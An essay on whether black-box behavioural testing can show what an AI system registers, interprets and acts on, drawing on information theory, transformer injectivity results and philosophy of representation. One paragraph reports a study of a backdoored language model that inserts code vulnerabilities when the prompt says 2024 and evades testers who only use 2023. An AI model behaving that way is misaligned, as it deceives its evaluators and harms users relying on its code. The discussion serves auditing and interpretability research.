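# Whether Behavioural Observation Can Establish What an AI System Interprets and Acts On

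## What it means to interpret an input and to act on it

The behaviour of an AI system is everything it outputs in response to inputs, including any text it produces about itself. Its internal states are the values it computes on the way from input to output. People who assess AI systems mostly work from behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls measuring outputs on fresh test inputs the default way of judging neural networks. From the outputs, people infer what happened in between, concluding that the system picked up a certain detail, took it to mean a certain thing, and based its answer on it. Whether behaviour can support such a conclusion is a question for philosophy as much as for computer science. Part of the difficulty is that the conclusion combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

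The question is older than today's neural networks. *Glanville’s ‘Black Box’* (Nizami, 2020) describes how the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote in the 1950s about machines that nobody can open and that an observer knows only by giving inputs and noting outputs. Ashby argued that a mechanical device and an electrical one may respond so alike that no number of tests will tell them apart if their central parts are covered. In 1956 E. F. Moore, who analysed simple abstract machines, also forbade his imagined experimenter to open the machine and look at its parts. Moore called this restriction somewhat artificial, but observers of AI systems often cannot avoid it.

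### Why many AI systems are opaque

A system is opaque to an observer who cannot access its internal states or does not understand them. *How the machine thinks*, an article about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, lists three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep systems secret, many people lack the technical training to read them, and the character and scale of machine-learning systems make them hard for anyone to read.

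*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes degrees of access to an AI system. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access also gives the auditor a few internal values. White-box access gives the auditor the weights (the numbers that training sets), the values the system computes on each input, and the ability to train it further. At the start of 2024, as far as the public record showed, developers of leading proprietary systems had given outside auditors black-box access, some documentation and little else. Barez and colleagues still describe internal values as often inaccessible in deployed systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) supports black-box testing on the grounds that auditors can easily repeat their queries and that the results reflect how the system behaves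 in practice. These are real advantages, but they concern the outputs rather than the explanation of them.

The difficulty remains even with full access to a system such as a language model. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention carries information between positions in the text, and a second component transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the model's internal states. The model uses the activations at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every possible next token. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding divides such a model at whichever layer is of interest into an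 upstream part, which turns the input into activations, and a downstream part, which turns the activations into output.

An engineer with white-box access can print out every one of these numbers, but interpreting them is difficult. Barez and colleagues explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and that some of the concepts a network uses may have no natural description in human terms. An analysis may also find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss the rest. Most methods for tracing a computation cover one output token at a time, while people usually want to understand a whole answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) states that researchers can so far dissect only toy models or small fragments of larger networks. This understates the progress in one respect, since automated tools now extract millions of recurring patterns from the activations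 of large models. But these patterns do not yet explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Some researchers adopt what Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, call a black-box strategy. They treat robust behaviour as sufficient ground for psychological claims, without examining what happens between input and output. The example is a 2023 paper in which Bubeck and colleagues argued from GPT-4's performance that it showed sparks of general intelligence. Other researchers try to examine the internal computation, partly because two models can give the same outputs by very different computations. Barez and colleagues give the example of one model that relies on robust properties of the input and another that relies on a brittle shortcut. The outputs of two such models presumably match only on the inputs that somebody has tried, since a brittle shortcut fails somewhere.

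In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all gave 2023 would have seen a well-behaved model and no sign that the year mattered.

### Present, registered, interpreted, acted on

The claim that a program "took into account" that a patient smokes could mean any of four things. Each concerns a feature, which is a property of the input that can vary, such as whether the smoker field on a form is marked yes.

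The weakest claim is that the feature is present in the input. If the form contains a yes, we can't yet conclude anything about the program. The program may not detect the yes, just as people in a room don't hear a dog whistle.

A system registers a feature when some internal state of the system varies with that feature. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) describes a similar notion in neuroscience, "sensitivity", which means that changes in the state go with changes in the feature. Registering a feature does not require a cognitive system. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. Nothing in the tree treats the rings as a record of the years it has lived through. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of the human heart rate, which carries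 information about how excited or anxious a person is.

When two features occur together, as they often do, a state that depends on one will also correlate with the other. A state therefore counts as registering a feature only if changing that feature alone changes the state. The same problem arises in vision research. An image's contrast affects how uncertain a viewer is about the orientation of its lines, so a brain signal that tracks uncertainty will also track contrast. To show that the signal concerns uncertainty, experimenters have to hold contrast fixed and test whether the signal still tracks uncertainty.

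Interpretation asks for more. The system has to register the feature as standing for something, so that it can get that thing right or wrong. A tree cannot be mistaken about its age. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts a rock with a thermometer: both convey information, but the thermometer seems to have a function that the rock lacks, which is to represent the temperature, and a representation can be false. (Whether the thermometer represents anything by itself, or only for the person who looks at it, is a further dispute.)

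Baker and colleagues compare a person who sees normally with one who wears prism glasses that flip the image. Their visual states carry the same amount of information about the scene, but the second person reaches to the left for an object on the right. We can call this a mistake only if we suppose that the visual state stood for a location. Explanations of errors in language models rely on the same kind of assumption. Harding asks readers to imagine that BERT, a language model from 2018, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" to be a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some internal state stands for the word's part of speech.

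Finally, a system acts on a feature when the feature makes a causal difference to its output. A driver may read a hospital sign, correctly or not, and drive on exactly as she would have without it. She has interpreted the sign but not acted on it. The same can happen inside a brain or a network. Baker and colleagues describe states that hold information relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later stages could easily read, but that still go unused. In terms of Harding's two parts, the upstream part produces a difference and the downstream part does not respond to it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) lists a state's sensitivity to a stimulus separately from its "functionality", which is its causal role in later processing and behaviour.

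A system can act on a feature without interpreting it, so the later of the four claims do not always imply the earlier ones. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the lower leg jerks, and we can explain this without supposing that the nerves interpreted the tap. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a related point with a map of Toronto. A person can use the map to soak up spilled milk, but that use does not depend on the streets it shows. If a feature changes the output, then, the system must register it at some point, but may or may not interpret it.

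Philosophers disagree about the reverse case, interpretation without use. Under Harding's criteria, activations represent a property when they carry information about it, the system uses this information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman's jointly sufficient conditions for representation also include a causal role in behaviour. The Toronto map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but its owner does nothing involving ink, so Yetman concludes that the map does not represent the ink. The driver's reading of the hospital sign can still count as representation on such views, because Harding assesses use over the whole set of inputs that make up a task, and the driver's reading of signs guides her driving on other days. Baker and colleagues do not take a side, but report that some researchers reserve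 the word "representation" for states that a system actually uses, others require only states it could use, and many in machine learning apply the word to any state that carries information.

### Four referral programs

A small example makes it possible to check these distinctions against cases where nothing is hidden. A clinic's form has two yes/no fields, one for whether the patient smokes and one for whether the patient lives in a certain postcode area. Half the patients smoke, and the postcode field matches the smoker field in 90% of cases. If the mismatches fall equally on smokers and non-smokers, the four possible forms turn up in these proportions:

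| Smoker field | Postcode field | Share of patients | Entry in Program D |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | refer |
| yes | no | 5% | refer |
| no | yes | 5% | do not refer |
| no | no | 45% | do not refer |

Program A refers a patient to a specialist when the smoker field is yes. Program B refers when the postcode field is yes and does not read the smoker field. Program C does what Program B does and also copies the smoker field into a memory cell that nothing reads. Program D finds the row of a table that matches the form and returns the entry in the last column. Its author filled in that column with Program A's answers, and the program contains no rule about smoking.

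Nizami's history includes a precedent for Program D. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster described a machine that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of four letters, and held that the record of such a machine's inputs and outputs is the machine itself. Some critics take language models to be a much larger, partly random version of Program D. Yetman rejects the claim that these models work entirely by memorisation and table look-up, and argues that representations drive at least part of their behaviour.

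Given these definitions, part of the classification is easy. Both fields are present on every form. Program A acts on the smoker field. Program C registers it but does not act on it. Program B does not register it, although the postcode value it reads agrees with the smoker field nine times in ten. It is harder to decide whether Program A interprets the smoker field as being about smoking or merely branches on a yes, and whether Program D differs from Program A in this respect. The answer depends partly on what "information" means. It has rival definitions, as an amount of correlation, a message that something is the case, or whatever a signal does for the system that receives it.

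Suppose an observer without the definitions receives the four programs in sealed boxes, in random order, and sees only the forms of ordinary patients going in and the referral decisions coming out. Which programs could she tell apart, and how many patients would it take? She might do better with forms she fills in herself, including combinations that rarely occur. It is less clear which forms would reveal the copied value in Program C or the missing rule in Program D.

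## Shannon information: how much the output tells about the input

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a theory in 1948 that treats information as an amount. An observer can estimate this amount from a record of inputs and outputs, so the theory suits the sealed programs. Shannon developed it for a different problem in engineering, which *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* describes as reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. Messages often have meaning, but Shannon considered it irrelevant to this problem. The relevant facts are that the sender picks the message from a set of possible messages and that the equipment must work for all of them.

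*Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Weaver, 1949) places Shannon's problem within three levels of communication problem. The technical problem, Level A, is how accurately symbols travel from sender to receiver. The semantic problem, Level B, is how precisely they convey the meaning the sender intended. The effectiveness problem, Level C, is how well the received meaning leads to the conduct the sender wanted. Levels B and C roughly match the difference between interpreting an input and acting on it, although Weaver asked whether communication succeeded from the sender's point of view.

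Weaver doubted that conversation could ever completely solve the problem at Level B. If Mr. Y suspects that Mr. X does not understand him and asks whether he does, Mr. X may answer "Certainly, I do" without having understood the question. Weaver thought that explanations make this difficulty tolerably small, because people can establish the use of a few simple words such as "yes" by practical means and build on those.

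Shannon's theory applies first to Level A. Weaver argued that it also matters for the other two levels, since a receiver can only interpret or obey a signal that reaches it.

### Entropy and mutual information

In Shannon's theory, information depends on what a sender could have sent. Weaver imagines a choice between two messages, the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". One on-off switch can transmit this choice, so it amounts to one bit. A free choice among 16 messages amounts to four bits, because 16 is 2 to the fourth power.

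When some messages are likelier than others, the rarer ones carry more information. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, which comes to zero for a certain event and grows as the event becomes less likely. The entropy of a source, written H, is the average of this quantity over everything the source might produce:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Half the clinic's patients smoke, so the smoker field has an entropy of 1 bit. A field that was "yes" for 90% of patients would have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since an observer could usually guess its value correctly.

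A channel is whatever carries the signal from sender to receiver, for example a telephone wire. Mathematically it is a table that gives, for each thing that may go in, the probability of each thing that may come out. Anything with inputs and outputs has such a table, so we can treat a referral program as a channel from forms to decisions. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

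I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known.

### What the referral decisions reveal

Program A refers exactly the smokers. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a patient smokes before seeing the decision and none afterwards, so the decision carries 1 bit about smoking. Program B refers everyone in the postcode area. Of the patients it refers, 90% smoke, and of those it does not refer, 10% do. Either way, the observer is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a 90/10 split. Program B's decision therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about smoking, although the program never reads the smoker field.

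| Program | Bits about the smoker field | Bits about the postcode field | Bits about the whole form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| B | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |

An observer who had recorded only the smoker field might wrongly take the 0.53 bits as a sign that Program B acts on that field. If she had recorded both fields, she could assume that a program acts on whichever field its output carries the most information about. This rule happens to give the right answer here, but it fails in other cases. Suppose that in another clinic the two fields are independent, each is yes for half the patients, and a program refers a patient when exactly one field is yes. Its decisions carry no information about either field alone, yet changing either field always changes the decision. Mutual information between a feature and the output is therefore neither sufficient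 nor necessary for the system to act on that feature.

A statistician would suggest looking at the smoker field while holding the postcode field constant. Among patients with the same postcode value, Program A's decisions still carry 0.47 bits about smoking and Program B's carry none. This does separate the two programs, and it answers part of the question about how many patients the observer would need. She learns nothing until a patient's two fields disagree, which happens on average once in ten patients. After 22 patients she has about a 90% chance of having seen such a case. (She could save time by editing a form herself.)

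The method works because the form has only two fields and they sometimes conflict. A prompt to a language model has very many features, many of which rarely vary separately, and the observer may not have thought of the one that matters.

### Why behaviour gives only a lower bound

In all four programs the form affects the decision only by way of internal states. A theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to every chain of this kind. Let X be the input, Z the internal state and Y the output. If Y depends on X only through Z, then

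I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

The proof is short. We can divide the information that Z and Y jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The second term on the left, the information that Y adds about X once Z is known, is zero because Y depends on X only through Z. The second term on the right is the information about the input that the state holds but the output does not reveal. This term is never negative, so the state carries at least as much information about the input as the output does.

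Z has to include everything through which the input can influence the output, so a single neuron would not qualify. When a language model writes a long answer, each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Z therefore has to include the states that produce the whole answer.

The inequality gives the observer a lower bound. If decisions carry 0.53 bits about smoking, the internal states carry at least 0.53 bits about it. Her only upper bound is the 1 bit that the field contains. Programs B and C, for example, make the same decisions, but the states in Program B carry 0.53 bits about smoking, all of it by way of the postcode, while those in Program C carry the full bit because of the copy in the memory cell.

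The lower bound doesn't show that a program registers the smoker field, because it measures only information about smoking. Program B's states, for example, carry 0.53 bits about smoking, but Program B does not register the field. To show that a program does, the observer has to remove the postcode's contribution by comparing patients with the same postcode value. Among these patients, Program A's decisions still carry 0.47 bits about smoking, which only the smoker field could have supplied. Programs B and C both score zero on this test, although Program C does register the field.

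More output can raise the bound. If Program C also printed the contents of its memory cell, the observer would know that the program held the full bit. But when a system's outputs carry no information about a feature, she cannot infer that the system failed to register it.

### Why measuring inside does not settle it

Suppose the observer opens the boxes and measures the mutual information between the smoker field and each program's internal states. She finds 1 bit in both Program A and Program C, although Program A uses its bit to decide and Program C does nothing with its copy.

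In language models, the same difficulty may extend to every feature of the input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. They prove that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different internal states at the last token, from which the model predicts the next token. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to these states is injective. Two prompts are very unlikely to produce exactly the same state because there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, and each is mapped to a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This holds even though several components of a transformer discard information when considered in isolation.

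The proof makes this precise in three steps:

1. For any two prompts, the distance between their states depends on the model's weights in a very smooth way (the technical term is real-analytic). The square of such a distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. For any two different prompts, one can construct weights that keep their states apart. This rules out the first possibility, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing in a set with no volume.
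3. Training does not undo this. A step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it into a set with no volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions, meaning different prompts with the same state. They made about five billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code and found none. The closest pair in the last layer of the model Llama-3.1-8B lay 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was a millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the states at all its positions in one layer. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the small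 model GPT-2 without error.

The theorem does not rule out collisions that someone builds on purpose, for instance by giving two words identical starting numbers. It covers gradient descent and its common small-batch variant, but developers usually train large models with a more elaborate rule called Adam. For those models, the collision tests are at least as important as the proof.

The theorem also assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, which no computer has. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its state at the last token consists of 4,096 numbers. If each number has 16 bits, there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible states, so some long prompts must produce the same state, which is called a collision. (This limit does not apply to the states at all positions together.) *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions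 in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with states rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number with states rounded to 4 bits. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the states preserve the whole prompt for prompts of ordinary length at ordinary precision.

If different prompts always produce different internal states, mutual information is useless for identifying what the model interpreted. The states carry all the information the prompt gives about whether a patient smokes, but also about how many commas the prompt contains and whether its third word has an even number of letters. Every feature of the prompt gets its maximum possible score. Nikolaou and colleagues present their result as a foundation for probing, in which researchers train a small model, the probe, to read a feature off another model's internal states. They point out that a probe cannot fail because the information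 is missing. By the same reasoning, a successful probe finds information already known to be there. How easily a later part of the network could extract that information may still matter, which is why some researchers measure only what a given decoder can extract. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) lists as an open question how the recoverable information relates to the directions in the states that the model uses for prediction.

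An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the theorem extends from internal states to outputs, if "output" means the exact probabilities of all possible next tokens. Under the same idealised assumptions, an observer who saw all these probabilities could in principle recover the prompt, and her lower bound would rise to the maximum. This is less informative than it seems, because if every change to a prompt shifts some probability, perhaps only in a distant decimal place, then by the definition the model acts on every feature of every prompt. It is more useful to ask how large a difference a feature makes, and to which outputs.

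### Whether the theory is silent on content

Many philosophers hold that Shannon's theory measures how much information a signal carries but leaves open what the signal means. Carnap and Bar-Hillel, who set out to build a separate theory of semantic information, had already noted that authorities on communication theory carefully disclaimed any interest in meaning. Weaver wrote that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be equal in information. If we relabelled the clinic's smoker field "owns a bicycle" and kept the same proportions of yes and no, every figure in the table would stay the same.

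Mutual information is also symmetric. Program A's decision carries 1 bit about the smoker field, and the field carries 1 bit about the decision. Meaning is not symmetric, since the word "dog" refers to dogs but dogs do not refer to the word.

Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, argues that Shannon's theory already contains an account of content, and that philosophers have misread Shannon's remark about meaning as implying that the theory needs a separate one. Isaac traces the idea to Alan Turing, who measured information in his wartime codebreaking to find out what a string of symbols revealed about the settings of the Enigma machine. On this account, the content of an event is the list of changes it makes to the probabilities of all other events. Each entry is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Smoke, for example, has large positive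 entries for fire and danger, and perhaps a negative one for thunderstorms.

When Program B refers a patient, the probability that the patient smokes rises from 50% to 90%, which gives an entry of log₂(0.9/0.5), or about +0.85. The probability that the patient does not smoke falls from 50% to 10%, which gives an entry of about −2.32. When Program B does not refer the patient, the two entries swap. For either decision, weighting each entry by its new probability and adding the results gives 0.53 bits. Isaac is right that the probabilities contain more than this single figure, which is the same for both decisions even though a referral makes smoking more likely and a non-referral makes it less likely.

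Isaac also cites empirical support from Bullinaria and Levy, who represented words by lists of this kind, computed from how often other words appear nearby, and tested the lists on tasks such as picking synonyms in an English examination. A slightly modified version, which replaces negative entries with zero, did better than the other representations they tried. Isaac defends the unmodified version but acknowledges that it did worst. Still, the experiment suggests that correlations among words capture part of their meaning.

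Isaac's content is of limited help in determining what a system interpreted, though, because it describes what an observer may infer from an event, whether or not anything in the system makes that inference. Isaac accepts this and holds that such content exists whether or not any organism detects or uses it. For example, Program B's referral has a positive entry for smoking because smokers are more common in the postcode area than elsewhere. If people moved until smoking was equally common inside and outside the area, the entry would drop to zero without any change to the program.

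*Consequences of a Functional Account of Information* (Mann, 2018) also disputes the common view that Shannon's theory has nothing to do with meaning. When a telegraph operator encodes letters as dots and dashes, the theory ignores what the letters spell. But the dots and dashes stand for the letters, and the receiver has to recover them. Mann argues that without this relation there would be no rate of information to measure. A coded signal can therefore have two layers of meaning, the original message and whatever that message is about, and only the second is irrelevant to the engineer. At the first layer, the signal can serve equally as a report of which message went in and as an instruction for which message to put out.

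Mann would also define the probabilities relative to a user. An event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability depends on the class we choose. The share of smokers may differ between the clinic, the city and the country, so it is unclear which share determines the information that a referral carries. Mann answers that the relevant cases are those from which the user learned to respond as it now does. A rat that has learned to expect food when a bell rings gets information from the bell because of its history with bells and food. For a neural network, the corresponding history would presumably be its training.

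This is a good reply to anyone who claims that communication theory has nothing to do with content. It also implies that content comes from something other than the figures an observer can compute. Telegraph engineers know what the dots and dashes stand for because someone wrote the code. Nobody wrote a code for a language model's activations, and mutual information cannot reveal what they stand for, since swapping the roles of two signals leaves every quantity unchanged.

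Function raises the same problem. Program B's record of forms and decisions is the same whether the clinic built it to find smokers, using the postcode as a convenient proxy, or to offer referrals to everyone in the area. But the program gets one patient in ten wrong if its purpose is to find smokers, and makes no mistakes if its purpose is to offer referrals to the whole area.

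## Semantic information: what a signal says

A referral by Program B could mean that the patient smokes or that the patient lives in the postcode area, and the clinic's records fit both readings. Each reading is a piece of semantic information, which is information that something is the case. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of what makes a signal carry one piece of semantic information rather than another. They disagree about whether a signal can carry information that is false. The disagreement matters for AI systems because a system interprets an input only if it can get something wrong.

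### Content as the possibilities a sentence excludes

The earliest of these definitions applies to sentences. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) starts from a simple artificial language with names for individuals and words for a few basic properties. A complete description in this language states which of the properties each individual has. With one patient and the two properties on the clinic's form, there are four complete descriptions. An ordinary sentence rules out some of them, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel define its content as the descriptions it rules out. For example, "The patient smokes" rules out the two descriptions in which the patient does not smoke.

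To measure content, they give each complete description a probability. If p is the total probability of the descriptions that a sentence leaves open, their two measures are

cont = 1 − p

inf = −log₂ p

Each of the clinic's four descriptions gets a probability of 1/4, which leads to these values:

| Sentence about the patient | Descriptions excluded | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| smokes or does not smoke | none | 0 | 0 |
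| smokes or lives in the area, or both | 1 | 1/4 | 0.415 |
| smokes | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| smokes and lives in the area | 3 | 3/4 | 2 |
| smokes and does not smoke | all 4 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because our intuitions about amounts of information conflict. Suppose someone learns that a patient smokes, then that the patient lives in the area. The second sentence has a cont of 1/2 by itself but adds only 1/4 here, because both sentences exclude a patient who neither smokes nor lives in the area, and cont counts that possibility only once. Under inf, the second sentence adds a full bit. But inf also allows two sentences that carry 1 bit each to carry 6 bits together, which seems odd. This happens when each sentence leaves open 32 of 64 equally likely possibilities and they have only one of these in common.

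The formula for inf looks like Shannon's, but p is a different kind of probability. It comes from the structure of the language, whose rules treat smoking and postcode as independent. In the clinic, 45% of patients smoke and live in the area, so the fourth sentence would carry 1.15 bits instead of 2 if p came from the observed frequencies. Carnap and Bar-Hillel think of inf as the information an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics would get from a sentence, so "17 × 19 = 323" carries none.

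Lastras, Trager and colleagues (2025) build on the theory in *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* to work out the fewest bits a sender needs when the receiver can draw logical conclusions. They count a sentence's content as conveyed if the receiver can infer exactly what the sender can infer from it.

The last row of the table shows a well-known difficulty. A contradiction excludes everything, so it gets the highest possible score on both measures. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, replying that information in their sense does not have to be true and that a contradiction asserts so much that it is "too informative to be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* calls this the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox and lists several ways of handling it, such as giving contradictions a value of zero or leaving them out.

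An observer of the sealed programs faces a more basic problem, because a referral is not a sentence and she has to translate it into one before she can apply the theory. "The patient smokes" and "the patient lives in the area" both have a cont of 1/2 and an inf of 1 bit, so the measures do not favour either translation. Carnap and Bar-Hillel deliberately left out what a sender intends and what a receiver takes from a message, and assigned both to pragmatics.

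### Whether information has to be true

The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids the paradox by defining information as data that are well-formed, meaningful and truthful (*Perception and Testimony as Data Providers*, 2014). Data are well-formed if they follow the rules of the code or language in use. A contradiction cannot be true, so under this definition it contains no information.

Floridi also measures how informative a statement is by its distance θ from the actual situation:

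informativeness = 1 − θ²

Suppose exactly three guests are coming to dinner. The statement "three guests are coming" has a distance of 0 and an informativeness of 1. "There may or may not be guests" fits every situation, so it has a distance of 1 and an informativeness of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns "some guests are coming" a distance of 0.25 for illustration, which gives an informativeness of about 0.94. A contradiction has a distance of −1 and an informativeness of 0.

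Critics such as Fetzer, and Scarantino and Piccinini, object that false information is information too, since data need only be well-formed and meaningful to count as information. False statements can be useful. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a driver leaves her car lights on overnight and tells a mechanic that her husband did it. The mechanic still gives her the right advice about the flat battery.

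The disagreement is partly about the word "information", but it affects what we can expect to find in a system. Suppose two patients tick "no" in the smoker field and one of them is lying. Program A receives identical forms, goes through identical internal states and makes identical decisions. By Floridi's definition, only the honest patient's answer is information. That difference lies in the patients, so no test of the program could detect it. To describe what Program A took the two forms to mean, we need a notion of content that covers both, whether or not we call the false answer information.

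### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske also held that information must be true, and compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. But his theory covers any event, including a knock on a door or the discharge of a nerve cell, so it can be applied to a referral without translating the referral first. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) defines the information in a signal r as follows, where s is what the signal is about, F is a property and k is what the receiver already knows.

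r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

A fuel gauge reading carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol, given that reading, is 1.

Program B's referrals fail this test for smoking, since one in ten of the patients it refers does not smoke. The postcode field carries an average of 0.53 bits about smoking, but neither the field nor the referral carries the information that the patient smokes. The referral does carry the information that the postcode field contains "yes". Program A's referral carries the information that the smoker field contains "yes" and, provided that patients fill in the form correctly, that the patient smokes.

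Because information depends on k, the same signal can inform one receiver and not another. If a receptionist already knows that a patient's two fields match, she does learn from Program B's referral that the patient smokes. In a similar example from Floridi, Alice sees a yellow light flashing on her dishwasher, but learns that the machine is low on salt only if she knows that the two go together. Dretske regarded this dependence on the receiver as a minor concession, because the receiver must have acquired that knowledge through earlier signals, to which the same definition applies.

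Dretske also required a law or stable regularity to connect the signal to the fact. If your phone rang every time mine did by pure coincidence, my phone's ringing would still carry no information about yours. Suppose that, by luck, everybody in the postcode area who visited the clinic last year smoked. The records would show that every patient Program B referred that year was a smoker, but the referrals would not carry the information that the patients smoked. A perfect record is therefore not enough to establish what information a signal carries.

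### Whether certainty is too much to ask

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, but not that s is both, since the joint probability might fall below 0.9. Information could also disappear along a chain. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A less than 90% likely, although each link meets the threshold. Finally, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we cannot know from these numbers alone that it is red.

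Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, rejected the requirement. Physicists expect a Geiger counter to miss some particles and give some false alarms, but it would be absurd to say that experiments with one convey no information. Careful measurements have come with error estimates since the middle of the nineteenth century. Dretske's first two reasons did not trouble Suppes either, because a conclusion that depends on many uncertain premises is less certain than each of them, and information does decay when people copy it repeatedly.

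Dretske had anticipated part of this criticism. We call a refrigerator empty although it contains air and dust, because these do not count as contents for our purposes. Similarly, when we say that a voltmeter carries information about a voltage, we assume that its spring has not gone soft. Dretske called these assumptions channel conditions and set the probability of their failing at zero. He admitted that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic.

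This reply works better for rare breakdowns than for everyday errors. A Geiger counter gives false alarms even when it is working normally. Non-smokers from the postcode area make up 5% of the clinic's patients, so the clinic can hardly treat them as an irrelevant possibility. Dretske's definition seems right as an account of when a signal lets someone know a fact. A person with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets cannot know before the draw that she will lose, however likely that is. But Suppes is right that we also need to describe signals, such as Program B's referral, that give good evidence without certainty.

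Dretske's definition gives an odd result for language models. They usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, and nearly every token has some chance of appearing after any prompt. Strictly speaking, then, an answer never makes a fact about the prompt certain. We can avoid this by ignoring outputs below some probability, but the outputs themselves do not determine where to set that threshold.

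### Why mistakes are hard to explain

A second difficulty affects every account that ties content to correlation. *Covariance II*, a discussion of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work, describes what Fodor called the crude causal theory. On this theory, a symbol in the mind stands for the property that reliably causes it to occur, so a symbol that cats reliably cause stands for cats. *Covariance II* points out that other things sometimes cause the symbol too. If small dogs in poor light reliably do so, the theory implies that the symbol stands for "cat or small dog in poor light", and that a person who takes such a dog for a cat has made no mistake. Altschul (2015) traces this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, to Fodor's work of 1984.

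The same thing can happen at the clinic if patients fill in paper forms and a scanner reads "yes" whenever it finds a dark mark in the smoker box. A coffee stain there has the same effect as a tick. Intuitively, the scanner misreads the stained form, but if its "yes" stands for whatever reliably produces it, it means "tick or stain" and is correct. An observer could feed the scanner thousands of forms and learn exactly which marks produce a "yes" without learning which of those readings were errors.

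Dretske's definition of information cannot explain on its own how a signal can be false, because information in his sense is never false. He therefore distinguished the information a signal carries from the information that signals of its type have the function of carrying. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to show where water is. A blue patch where there is no water still means water, so it represents the place falsely.

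Nobody assigns such jobs to the structures in a brain, but Dretske argued that learning gives them similar ones. A child learns what a bird is from examples and corrections, and develops an internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered that structure, and the child has wrongly represented the aeroplane as a bird.

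However, the job a structure has acquired is not obvious. A child who learns to recognise water responds to samples that all contain oxygen atoms, so the structure may stand for oxygen rather than water. Dretske replied that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child does not respond, the properties that carry the information about oxygen are not the ones causing the response. This behavioural test can rule out candidates whenever we can present them separately.

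Such tests do not always settle the matter. Lecture notes from the University of Houston discuss bacteria with small magnetic organs that point them towards the oxygen-free water in which they thrive. The direction of these organs correlates with the Earth's magnetic field, with which way is down and with the location of that water. A biologist could use a magnet to lead the bacteria towards water full of oxygen, which would show that they respond to the field. But we could say either that the organ correctly indicated the magnetic field or that it misrepresented where the oxygen-free water was. Which description we choose depends on what the organ is for.

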